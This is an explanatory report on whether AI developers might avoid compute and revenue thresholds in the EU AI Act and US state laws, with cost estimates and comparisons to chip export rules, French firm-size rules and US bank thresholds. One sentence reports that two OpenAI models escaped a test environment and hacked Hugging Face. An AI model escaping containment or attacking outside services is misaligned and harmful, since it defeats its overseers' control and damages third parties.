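# Whether arbitrage around frontier AI thresholds is a serious practical risk

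## What are the thresholds, and what would count as arbitrage around them?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Since 2023, several governments have placed extra duties on the companies that build them, such as publishing safety plans, testing for dangerous abilities and reporting accidents. A threshold is a line in a law or policy beyond which a model, company or event triggers extra duties. Most legal thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Companies have also set capability thresholds for themselves, which depend on what a model can do, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon.

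Regulatory arbitrage means changing the form, size or place of an activity to escape a rule while keeping most of the activity's benefits. With AI, the worry is that a developer could build, test or release a powerful model in a way that avoids the rules for such models. How easily a developer could do this depends partly on what the thresholds measure.

### Why regulators count training operations

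Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single arithmetic step. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why regulators chose this measure. Models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, a regular pattern known as scaling laws, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without learning how the model works. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. Tests of a model's capabilities are a better guide to risk, but they are harder to run and can't be run until there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as an "initial filter" to decide who must report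 and test, and using the test results to decide which safeguards are needed.

Ability does not always rise steadily with compute, and a compute threshold cannot track sudden jumps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at about 2 x 10^22 operations.

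For a language model, the standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out the adjustment. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 as an open-weight model (anyone can download, run and modify its parameters), has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

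6 x 405 billion x 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so the formula counts only their active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, would need about 3.6 x 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. It would be more than twice the size of Llama 3.1 405B but use about a tenth of the compute.

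Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 processor running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 x 10^20 operations. At that rate, reaching 10^25 operations would take about 1,000 of these chips running for a year, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for which operations count toward the training compute total. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes everything meant to improve the model before release, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Heim and Koessler would count only the large first run. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. But they cite estimates that improvements made after the first run can help a model as much as 5 to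 20 times more training compute would. This matters for arbitrage because a rule that ignored the later stages would leave out some of the ways to make a model more capable that take the least compute.

### The lines as they stand

Three American states now use the same compute and revenue thresholds. The table lists their laws alongside the EU's, a lapsed federal order and the companies' own policies.

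| Threshold | Unit and level | Status, December 2026 | What it triggers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | In force; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
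| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations; also annual revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | In force | Transparency report for each new model, incident reports within 15 days. Above the revenue line: a public safety framework and catastrophic-risk assessments | $1 million per violation, for companies above the revenue line |
| New York RAISE Act | Same two lines as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement filed with the state | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one, for companies above the revenue line |
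| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same two lines as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Same as New York |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute above 10^26 operations | President Biden issued it in October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Notice to the federal government, results of adversarial testing, security measures for the model's parameters | None in the order itself |
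| Companies' own capability thresholds | A dangerous ability, as the company defines and tests it | Voluntary in origin; SB 53 now obliges large developers to define them | The safeguards in the company's own framework | None for a purely voluntary policy; $1 million per violation where SB 53 applies |

The European penalties are by far the heaviest. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, a 3% fine comes to $600 million. The Commission can now also evaluate models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the European threshold is less rigid than the American ones. A provider above 10^25 FLOP may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it, so training at 9 x 10^24 FLOP does not guarantee that a model will escape designation. The 10^25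 figure comes from the Act as adopted in 2024. In June 2026, the European Parliament passed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, judged "more cosmetic than real".

In the states, the revenue threshold matters more than the compute threshold. Under AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. (In everyday use, the term means a company whose models are among the most capable in existence.) But the civil-penalty clause applies only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The penalty clauses in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures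 Act* have the same limit. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, but these penalty clauses set no fine if it does neither.

The statutes also block some of the simplest ways to avoid the thresholds. All three count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a developer cannot get under the revenue threshold by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. They also add a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run, so splitting one run into stages does not help either. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws reach any developer whose models people in the three states can use, so moving abroad achieves little. A spin-off under truly separate control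 would still fall outside the affiliate rule. Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* describes language that lets regulators disregard a company structure set up in bad faith, but the violations section of New York's replacement text has no such clause.

Lawmakers keep changing these thresholds. New York first defined large developers by compute and set penalties of $10 million and $30 million. It then switched to revenue and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's definitions. It must consider how early a developer can tell that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify this. Both criteria favour compute over capability tests. A bipartisan federal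 draft bill would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026).

Capability thresholds give the company more discretion. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish how it defines and assesses dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses the tests and the levels. Once published, these choices are binding, because breaking its own framework counts as a violation. The developer could still avoid a threshold without changing the model, by testing less thoroughly or writing a more lenient definition.

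### Avoiding a line and merely falling below it

Deliberate avoidance occurs when a developer changes a model, test, company or release because of a threshold, and the model ends up outside the rule as a result. If the model is outside the rule for unrelated reasons, that is incidental non-coverage.

Suppose that Alder, a large AI company, plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, using 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP. Its lawyers point out that this would be its first model above California's threshold. Alder cuts the training data to 37.5 trillion tokens, which reduces the training compute to 9 x 10^25 FLOP, and recovers most of the lost ability by letting the model compute for longer each time it answers. Alder has deliberately avoided the threshold, and because it keeps most of the benefit of the larger run, this is arbitrage in the full sense.

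Birch, a smaller company, trains a model with 4 x 10^24 FLOP because it cannot afford more chips. Thanks to a better training method, the model matches the leading systems of two years earlier. Nobody at Birch has read SB 53, and the company would have trained the same model if the law did not exist. Birch is a case of incidental non-coverage, even if its model is the more dangerous of the two.

The two companies differ in whether they would have done the same thing without the threshold. Motives will often be mixed. A company may shrink a training run mainly to save money and also welcome the lighter paperwork, in which case the rule did not change its decision.

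Incidental non-coverage is bound to grow under a fixed threshold as training becomes more efficient. Heim and Koessler treat these efficiency gains as gradual technical progress "rather than an active circumvention". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms effectively double the compute available for training every nine months. At that rate, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 6 x 10^24 three years (four doublings) later, which is below even the European threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised the same concern that a rule could miss smaller models that gain worrying abilities through more efficient training. California's legislators acknowledged in a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

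The two problems need different remedies. A rule against bad-faith restructuring might catch Alder but would do nothing about Birch, whose model would be covered only if legislators lowered the threshold or measured something other than compute.

Some avoidance does little harm. Heim and Koessler point out that, with the same design and training method, less compute generally means a less capable and so less risky model. If Alder had cut its training run and accepted a weaker model, it would have avoided the threshold deliberately, but the public would have lost little. Harmful arbitrage needs a substitute for the missing training compute. Candidates include longer computation when the model answers and distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

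### What would show avoidance, and what would make it serious

The standard statistical sign of arbitrage is bunching, an unusual number of cases just below a threshold and too few just above it. This test is weak for AI models, partly because there are too few of them to show a gap. Crowell & Moring count only a handful of models above 10^26 operations so far, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Training compute is also growing quickly. Heim and Koessler estimate that it grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate a developer goes from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months. At any given time, a few models will therefore be just below a threshold because their developers are still scaling up.

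The timing of a developer's decisions can be better evidence of arbitrage than a count of how many developers or models fall below a threshold. If a developer shrank a planned training run, delayed a release or reclassified a model shortly before a duty began, without a technical or financial reason, that would suggest it was responding to the rule. The dates to watch are August 2, 2026 in Europe, and January 1, 2027 and January 1, 2028 in the states. A new corporate structure that brought revenue under $500 million would be equally suspect.

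Internal statements would be the best evidence because they show motive directly, but they are also the least likely to surface. SB 53 forbids retaliation against safety staff who report dangers or violations, but the ban applies only to frontier developers as the statute defines them. Employees of a company that has always stayed below 10^26 operations would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

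Proof that avoidance happens would not make it serious. A workable measure is:

seriousness = how often avoidance happens x the harm the escaped duty would have prevented

The second term covers only the harm that the duty would have prevented, which may be a small part of the harm the model could do. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a billion-dollar accident, and a duty to test it would halve that chance. Each escape from the duty then costs the public $500,000 on average, and ten escapes a year cost $5 million. If the duty only required companies to publish a document online, and this changed nobody's behaviour, escapes would cost the public nothing, however dangerous the models were.

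Overlapping laws shrink the second term further. A developer that keeps a model at 9 x 10^25 FLOP to stay below the three states' thresholds is still at nine times the European threshold, so if it sells the model in Europe, it must evaluate it and report serious incidents there.

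## Why would a company racing for the frontier not simply stay under the line?

A company gains by staying under a threshold only if the duties above it would cost more than the profit it gives up by training a smaller model. With T for the threshold, avoidance pays when:

cost of the duties > profit from the run the company wants − profit from a run of size T

The right-hand side depends on how far above T the company wants to go.

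### What a smaller run costs the company

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI measured how a language model's loss, the standard measure of its prediction error, falls as training compute (C) grows:

loss ∝ C^-0.05

If a company stops a training run at the threshold T instead of at the larger size it wanted, rT, the model's loss is r^0.05 times as high. Stopping at T instead of 1.2T raises the loss by about 0.9%, and stopping at T instead of 10T raises it by about 12%. These percentages are rough because later research revised the formula.

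To turn them into money, suppose that every 1% cut in loss is worth the same amount to the company, and that the company picks the size of run at which the last dollar of compute just pays for itself. Let K be the cost of a run exactly at the threshold. Then:

profit given up = K x (r ln r − (r − 1))

The first term is the earnings lost, and the second is the compute bill saved.

GPT-4 gives a rough value for K. Its training run cost about $41 million, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates that the run used 2.1 x 10^25 operations. At the same price per operation, a run would cost about $20 million at the European threshold and $200 million at California's. Better chips have probably lowered both costs since.

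| Run the company wants | Rise in loss if it stops at T | Profit given up, for T = 10^26 and K = $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1T | 0.5% | $1 million |
| 1.2T | 0.9% | $3.8 million |
| 1.5T | 2.0% | $22 million |
| 2T | 3.5% | $77 million |
| 10T | 12% | $2.8 billion |

A company that cuts its training run slightly below its preferred size loses almost nothing, because the last operations barely earn back their cost. Deeper cuts remove compute that would have earned far more than it cost. If complying with the duties above the threshold costs $2 million, staying under California's threshold is worthwhile only for a company whose preferred run is less than about 14% above it. At the European threshold, where the run is cheaper, avoiding the same $2 million cost would be worthwhile for a company whose preferred run is up to about 48% above the threshold.

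Avoidance should therefore come from companies that want to train slightly more than the threshold allows. A company at the frontier is in that position only briefly. If its training compute grows fourfold a year, the rate that Heim and Koessler estimate, it moves from the threshold to 14% above it in about five weeks. Shrinking one run would only postpone the duties until the next model.

A 0.9% disadvantage could cost a company much more than $3.8 million if customers strongly prefer the best model, or less if they can't tell the difference. The company could make up for the missing compute with better data or by running the model for longer when it answers, but its rivals could apply the same methods to a larger model.

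### What the duties cost

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs is a December 2023 one by The Future Society, a think tank, based on the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, plus documentation and an outside evaluation that the model fails once and has to repeat. The total is about €1 million for a model at 10^25 operations and €1.4 million at 10^26, or 0.42% and 0.07% of the total investment in the model, including buying the chips. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules at the time, and its estimate leaves out the cost of protecting a model from theft, which the final Act requires. The $2 million used above rounds its figure up, but the true cost could be higher.

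American estimates for simple reporting are lower. In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. It expected the reports to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that this is 333 hours per company if there were 15. At about $100 an hour, the wage Rinehart uses for lawyers, that is $33,000 a year. Trade groups called the official figure far too low. The highest alternative Rinehart found was $815,500 a year, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company.

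Some estimates are higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites an estimate that the AI Act could add up to 17% to development costs. On a $200 million run that would be $34 million, far more than any of the itemised estimates. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* quotes a German government estimate of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year. That estimate covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which fall under different rules from frontier models.

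The extra cost is low partly because the laws mostly require what leading companies already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found that the bills that became law were modest and matched industry practice. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's SB 53 left out several stricter duties from an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, including yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. A company that already publishes a safety framework and tests its models would save little by avoiding a legal duty to do both.

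Delays could cost a company much more than paperwork does. In August 2026, OpenAI said that stronger security during training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But OpenAI was asking California to add such requirements to SB 53, so the law had not caused the cost or delays, and staying under its threshold would not have avoided them.

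The estimated compliance costs are tiny compared with the leading companies' training budgets and revenue. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier training programme in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. OpenAI's finance chief said that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, a compliance cost of $2 million would be less than an hour's revenue.

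Fines matter less than they might seem to, because a company pays them for breaking the rules, not for crossing the threshold. Under SB 53, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A company that cared only about money could cross the line, ignore one duty and risk a $1 million fine, which is less than the $3.8 million it would give up by shrinking a run from 1.2T to T. Repeated violations would increase both the fines and the damage to its reputation.

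European fines are large enough to affect whether staying under the threshold is worthwhile. Yew and colleagues argue that high compliance costs and heavy penalties push companies towards conduct that follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. The 7% fine they cite is for banned uses of AI, not for general-purpose models. For those models, a company with $20 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of $600 million. A 1% chance of breaking the rules by mistake and paying in full would add $6 million to the expected cost of being covered. If that brought the total cost to $8 million, staying under the European threshold would be worthwhile for runs up to about twice its size. But companies with that much revenue train well beyond this, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

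### The warnings about gaming

Critics predicted early on that developers would game compute thresholds. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, described two ways in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). A developer could hold down its training compute and recover the lost performance with other techniques. It could also limit the biological data in its training set, because President Biden's executive order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Yew and colleagues add that a developer could distil a small model from a larger one, or spread training over so many devices that the total becomes hard to measure. They call this "FLOP-gaming".

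Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a similar worry about a "regulatory cliff" at SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds. Few companies would shrink their business to escape a safety law, but one with revenue of $501 million might be able to stay under the revenue threshold by delaying a $2 million sale until January.

These warnings fit the calculation for companies near a threshold, and mid-tier developers such as Cohere are more likely than the leaders to be near one. But the warnings are predictions, and Yew and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was little documentation yet of companies avoiding the AI Act in this way. They relied heavily on examples from other industries. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is very unlikely to hide the training run and lie to the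 government about it. That is a good reply to fears of secret training, but it doesn't address developers who openly and lawfully stay under a threshold.

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, makes a different criticism in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024). He contrasts compute thresholds with American banking rules that become stricter as a bank grows. Banks generally want to grow, so such rules work against their ambitions, whereas compute is a cost that companies would try to cut even without a law. He cites the example of an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters.

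If Ball is right, fixed thresholds will weaken as more capable models fall below them. But this is incidental non-coverage, not arbitrage, because the developers would have saved the compute anyway. Ball does say thresholds add "yet another incentive" to economise. In the example above, cutting a run from 1.2 x 10^26 to 10^26 operations saves $40 million on compute and another $2 million on legal duties, so the law adds about 5% to a saving the company could already have made.

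Greater efficiency does not always lead to smaller training runs. A developer that finds a better training method can build the same model for less money or a stronger model for the same money. Frontier developers have tended to choose the stronger model, which is why their spending on training kept rising while their methods improved.

### How the leading companies responded to being covered

Companies had to decide publicly whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models in the Act's systemic-risk category. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty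 and went further than the Act.

The threshold still applies to Meta despite its refusal to sign, because the Act also covers non-signatories, which must show in some other way that they comply. The companies that signed were not necessarily enthusiastic about regulation, since signing gave them a simpler way to meet duties they already had. But xAI's choice is hard to reconcile with trying to avoid the threshold, because it accepted the one chapter that applies only to the most powerful models.

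OpenAI went further in California, asking the state on August 21, 2026 to strengthen SB 53. A month earlier, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes this as the first such request from a major AI lab. The company had opposed the bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and it supported SB 53 only after he had signed it. In August 2025 its global affairs chief, Lehane (2025), was still asking California to accept compliance with federal and international frameworks in place of state rules, in the letter *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. When OpenAI made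 its 2026 request, it was unclear whether legislators could act on it before their session ended.

Anthropic has supported a lower compute threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal rules that would cover developers of models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's level, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its own business would be covered. (Congress has since argued over a line at that level.)

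A more cynical explanation is that established companies want rules that burden their competitors. Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a regulatory "moat" by raising costs for smaller developers, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI made a similar point about costs when arguing against state rules in 2025: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The Future Society's figures support this, where compliance would take 1.34% of the investment in a model at 10^24 operations, about 19 times the share at 10^26.

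The details of the proposals fit this explanation only partly. OpenAI's requested changes would add duties for covered developers without moving SB 53's thresholds, so they would burden large rivals more than start-ups. Anthropic's spending and revenue tests would exempt most small companies, however much compute they used. Established companies may also be hoping for a federal law that overrides state laws in return. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's federal proposal specified this override in far more detail than its thresholds.

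Neither motive gives these companies a reason to stay below the line. A company that expects a rule to hurt its rivals more than itself is better off when the rule covers them all. By the same reasoning, smaller competitors are more likely to stay below the line, because the duties would take up a larger share of their budgets.

### Withholding a product instead

A company can also keep a model at full size and not offer it where the rule applies. Yew and colleagues list this kind of distancing from the EU market among the ways to avoid the AI Act. This is expensive for a leading developer. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, giving up a market that brings in 1% of its sales would cost $200 million a year, a hundred times the estimated cost of the duties.

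Meta and Apple withheld AI products from the EU in 2024, but the frontier threshold does not explain either case. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The underlying dispute was over privacy law and Meta's use of Europeans' posts as training data. Meta built the larger of these models on a 70-billion-parameter text model that had taken about 6 x 10^24 operations to train. Image training added roughly a quarter more, which kept the total below the threshold of 10^25. In the same month, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was well above the threshold, under a licence that did not exclude Europeans. If Meta had been trying to avoid the threshold, it would have withheld that model and released the smaller ones.

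Apple announced in June 2024 that it would delay Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products, and said this requirement could weaken its users' privacy and security. The law's thresholds are based on turnover, market value and number of users, not training compute. Apple brought the features to European iPhones in April 2025. Both companies made their decisions more than a year before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

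In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two of its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5, from all users. According to the American Action Forum, the White House had used export-control law to order the company to cut off foreign users, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone to avoid the risk of violating the order. The order named particular models, so training them with less compute would not have helped.

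## How common is avoidance where other industries face thresholds?

AI thresholds are too new, and too few models are near them, for anyone to measure how often developers avoid them. Governments have set similar thresholds for computer chips, workforces and bank assets, and there is much better evidence of how companies responded.

### Chips designed around the export limits

In October 2022, the US government restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it reached two limits at once:

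- processing performance of at least 4,800, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation
- an interconnect speed, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, of at least 600 gigabytes per second

A seller needed a licence for any chip that reached both limits, and the government's default was to refuse most applications, so in practice the rule was close to a ban.

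The A100, made by the leading AI chip company, Nvidia, exceeded the performance limit by 4% and was exactly at the interconnect limit. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling the A800, an A100 with a slower interconnect, in China. The H800, a similarly modified version of the newer H100, followed in March 2023.

| Chip | Processing performance | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Performance per square millimetre |
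|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 |
| H800, for China | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 |

The A800 and H800 kept their full processing performance on the government's measure. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slower interconnect leaves them idle some of the time. But engineers can rearrange the work to reduce the waiting, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s. The change also cost Nvidia little, because it could keep the same chip design and disable some of the links.

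The government closed this gap a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) was released on October 17 and took effect a month after that. It dropped the interconnect limit and added a limit on performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the interconnect limit. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip.

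The rule also created a lower tier. As Export Compliance Daily reported, it covered chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just under the 2,400 and 3.2 limits. It had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, so it was much worse for training. But the rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, which matters a great deal when a trained model is producing text. The government began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025, 18 months after the second rule, then allowed sales again that summer.

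Nvidia adapted much faster than the regulator did. It had some warning, because the government had sent it and AMD notices restricting their exports in late August 2022, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Even counting from then, the A800 took about ten weeks to appear, while the new definition took a year. A legislature amending a statute would usually need longer than the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can impose rules before asking for public comment.

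The argument that industry leaders have little reason to avoid a threshold may still hold for AI developers, even though Nvidia avoided one while leading its industry. Nvidia did not have to weaken its main product. It kept selling the full H100 elsewhere, and its Chinese customers could not legally buy an equally powerful American chip from anyone else. An AI developer that shrinks its best model has to compete with rivals' larger ones.

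### French firms with 49 employees

French firms that reach 50 employees must set up a works council (a body of elected staff representatives) and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and report more to the government. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records to study how these duties affected firm size. Its main estimates cover manufacturing, which had about 200,000 firms.

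To measure bunching, researchers have to estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the rule. In most countries, firm sizes roughly follow a power law:

number of firms with n employees ∝ n^-β

Garicano and colleagues estimated that β is about 1.8 in France, so there should be about 4% fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. Instead, the tax records show a bulge that starts at about 46 employees, a sharp drop at 50 and a shortage of firms up to about 59. Above that size, the numbers follow the power law again, but at a lower level than below the threshold. The width of the shortage indicates how far firms will shrink to avoid the duties. The lower level beyond it indicates how much the duties cost the firms that bear them, which Garicano and colleagues estimated as equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

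Firms also seemed to stop growing at the threshold. About 12% of firms with 49 employees were the same size a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47. In an average year, about 550 firms grew past 49 employees, roughly a fifth fewer than the 700 or so that grew past 47. A little of that difference would exist without any rule because larger firms are rarer.

The cost that produced this effect was not large. A firm at the edge of the shortage would ideally have 59 employees but does equally well by staying at 49. For that firm, the duties cost about €14,000 a year, less than half of one average salary. Saving that much was enough to make it give up a sixth of its workforce, because the last few employees a firm hires add little to its profit.

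The estimated cost to the whole economy was much larger, at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Most of this cost did not come from firms staying small. With flexible wages, nearly all of the 1.3% was the cost of complying, and firms being the wrong size reduced output by only 0.02% of GDP.

Later research suggests that many of these firms were larger than they reported. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, compared the headcount that employers wrote on their tax forms with one rebuilt from payroll records. The spike at 49 appeared in the tax forms but not in the payroll data. The share of firms under-reporting their size jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one person, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on,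 which is hard to explain as carelessness.

Garicano and colleagues considered misreporting and doubted that it mattered much, since France had 2,190 inspectors and heavy penalties for lying about staff. But Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, explain that a wrong headcount on this form carried no real penalty. The payroll data are the better evidence about the spike. Some firms probably did limit hiring, since hours worked per employee rose by 3.6% just below the threshold, as they would if firms used overtime instead.

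The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when declared headcount passed 49. Firms that under-reported their size therefore often escaped the duty to have one, much as they would have by actually shrinking.

### American banks just below $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, set thresholds for banks at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. At $10 billion, a bank had to run yearly stress tests, accept a cap on its debit-card fees and answer to a new consumer regulator. At $50 billion, it faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and had to plan for its own orderly failure.

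*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) compares the number of banks just above and just below each threshold. For every bank with $9–10 billion in assets, there were 1.09 banks with $10–11 billion before the Act and 0.42 after it. There was no such change at $20 billion or $40 billion, so a general preference for round numbers does not explain the drop. If the total number of banks in the two bands stayed the same, about 43% of those that would have been just above $10 billion moved below it.

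The study also worked out what the duties must have cost to cause this. If r is the size a bank would prefer, divided by the threshold, the share of profit it gives up by staying at the threshold is:

1 − (1 + ln r) / r

A bank that would prefer $11 billion in assets (r = 1.1) gives up only about 0.4% of its profit by staying at $10 billion. Banks that would prefer more than roughly $11 billion did not find it worth shrinking to avoid the extra duties, so the duties cost about as much as a 0.41% tax on profits. The extra duties at $50 billion cost another 0.11%, and the largest banks that would shrink to avoid them were those that would prefer about $52 billion. Industry surveys had put the Act's cost at between 1.8% and 9.9% of profits, which suggests some caution about AI companies' own estimates of compliance costs.

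In 2018, Congress relaxed many of these duties. The estimated cost at the $10 billion threshold fell by about half, the cost at the $50 billion threshold almost disappeared, and bunching shrank at both. This is good evidence that banks were responding to the duties.

Only some banks near a threshold tried to stay below it. In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly. Marsh and Jacobs, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that while some banks near a key threshold slowed down, others grew faster, mostly by merging. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a critic of these thresholds, points out that a merger spreads fixed compliance costs over a larger business. A bank that will have to comply anyway therefore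 has reason to end up well above the threshold.

The largest banks did not shrink to avoid the rules. Banks with more than $50 billion in assets were only 4% of the banks Alvero and colleagues studied but held 80% of the assets. Avoidance was common near $10 billion, but the thresholds still covered most of the industry's assets.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Avoidance was more likely in these cases because the measured quantity was easy to adjust, duties increased sharply at the threshold, and buyers accepted the reduced product or didn't notice a difference.

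| Threshold | Cheap to adjust? | Jump in duties | Do buyers accept the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip interconnect speed | Yes | Near-ban on sales to China | Yes, since they cannot legally buy the full chip |
| French workforce | Yes, above all on paper | About €14,000 a year for a firm with 59 employees | Customers have little reason to notice |
| Bank assets | Yes, for cuts of up to about 10% | 0.41% of profits at $10 billion | Mostly, though some borrowers may go elsewhere |
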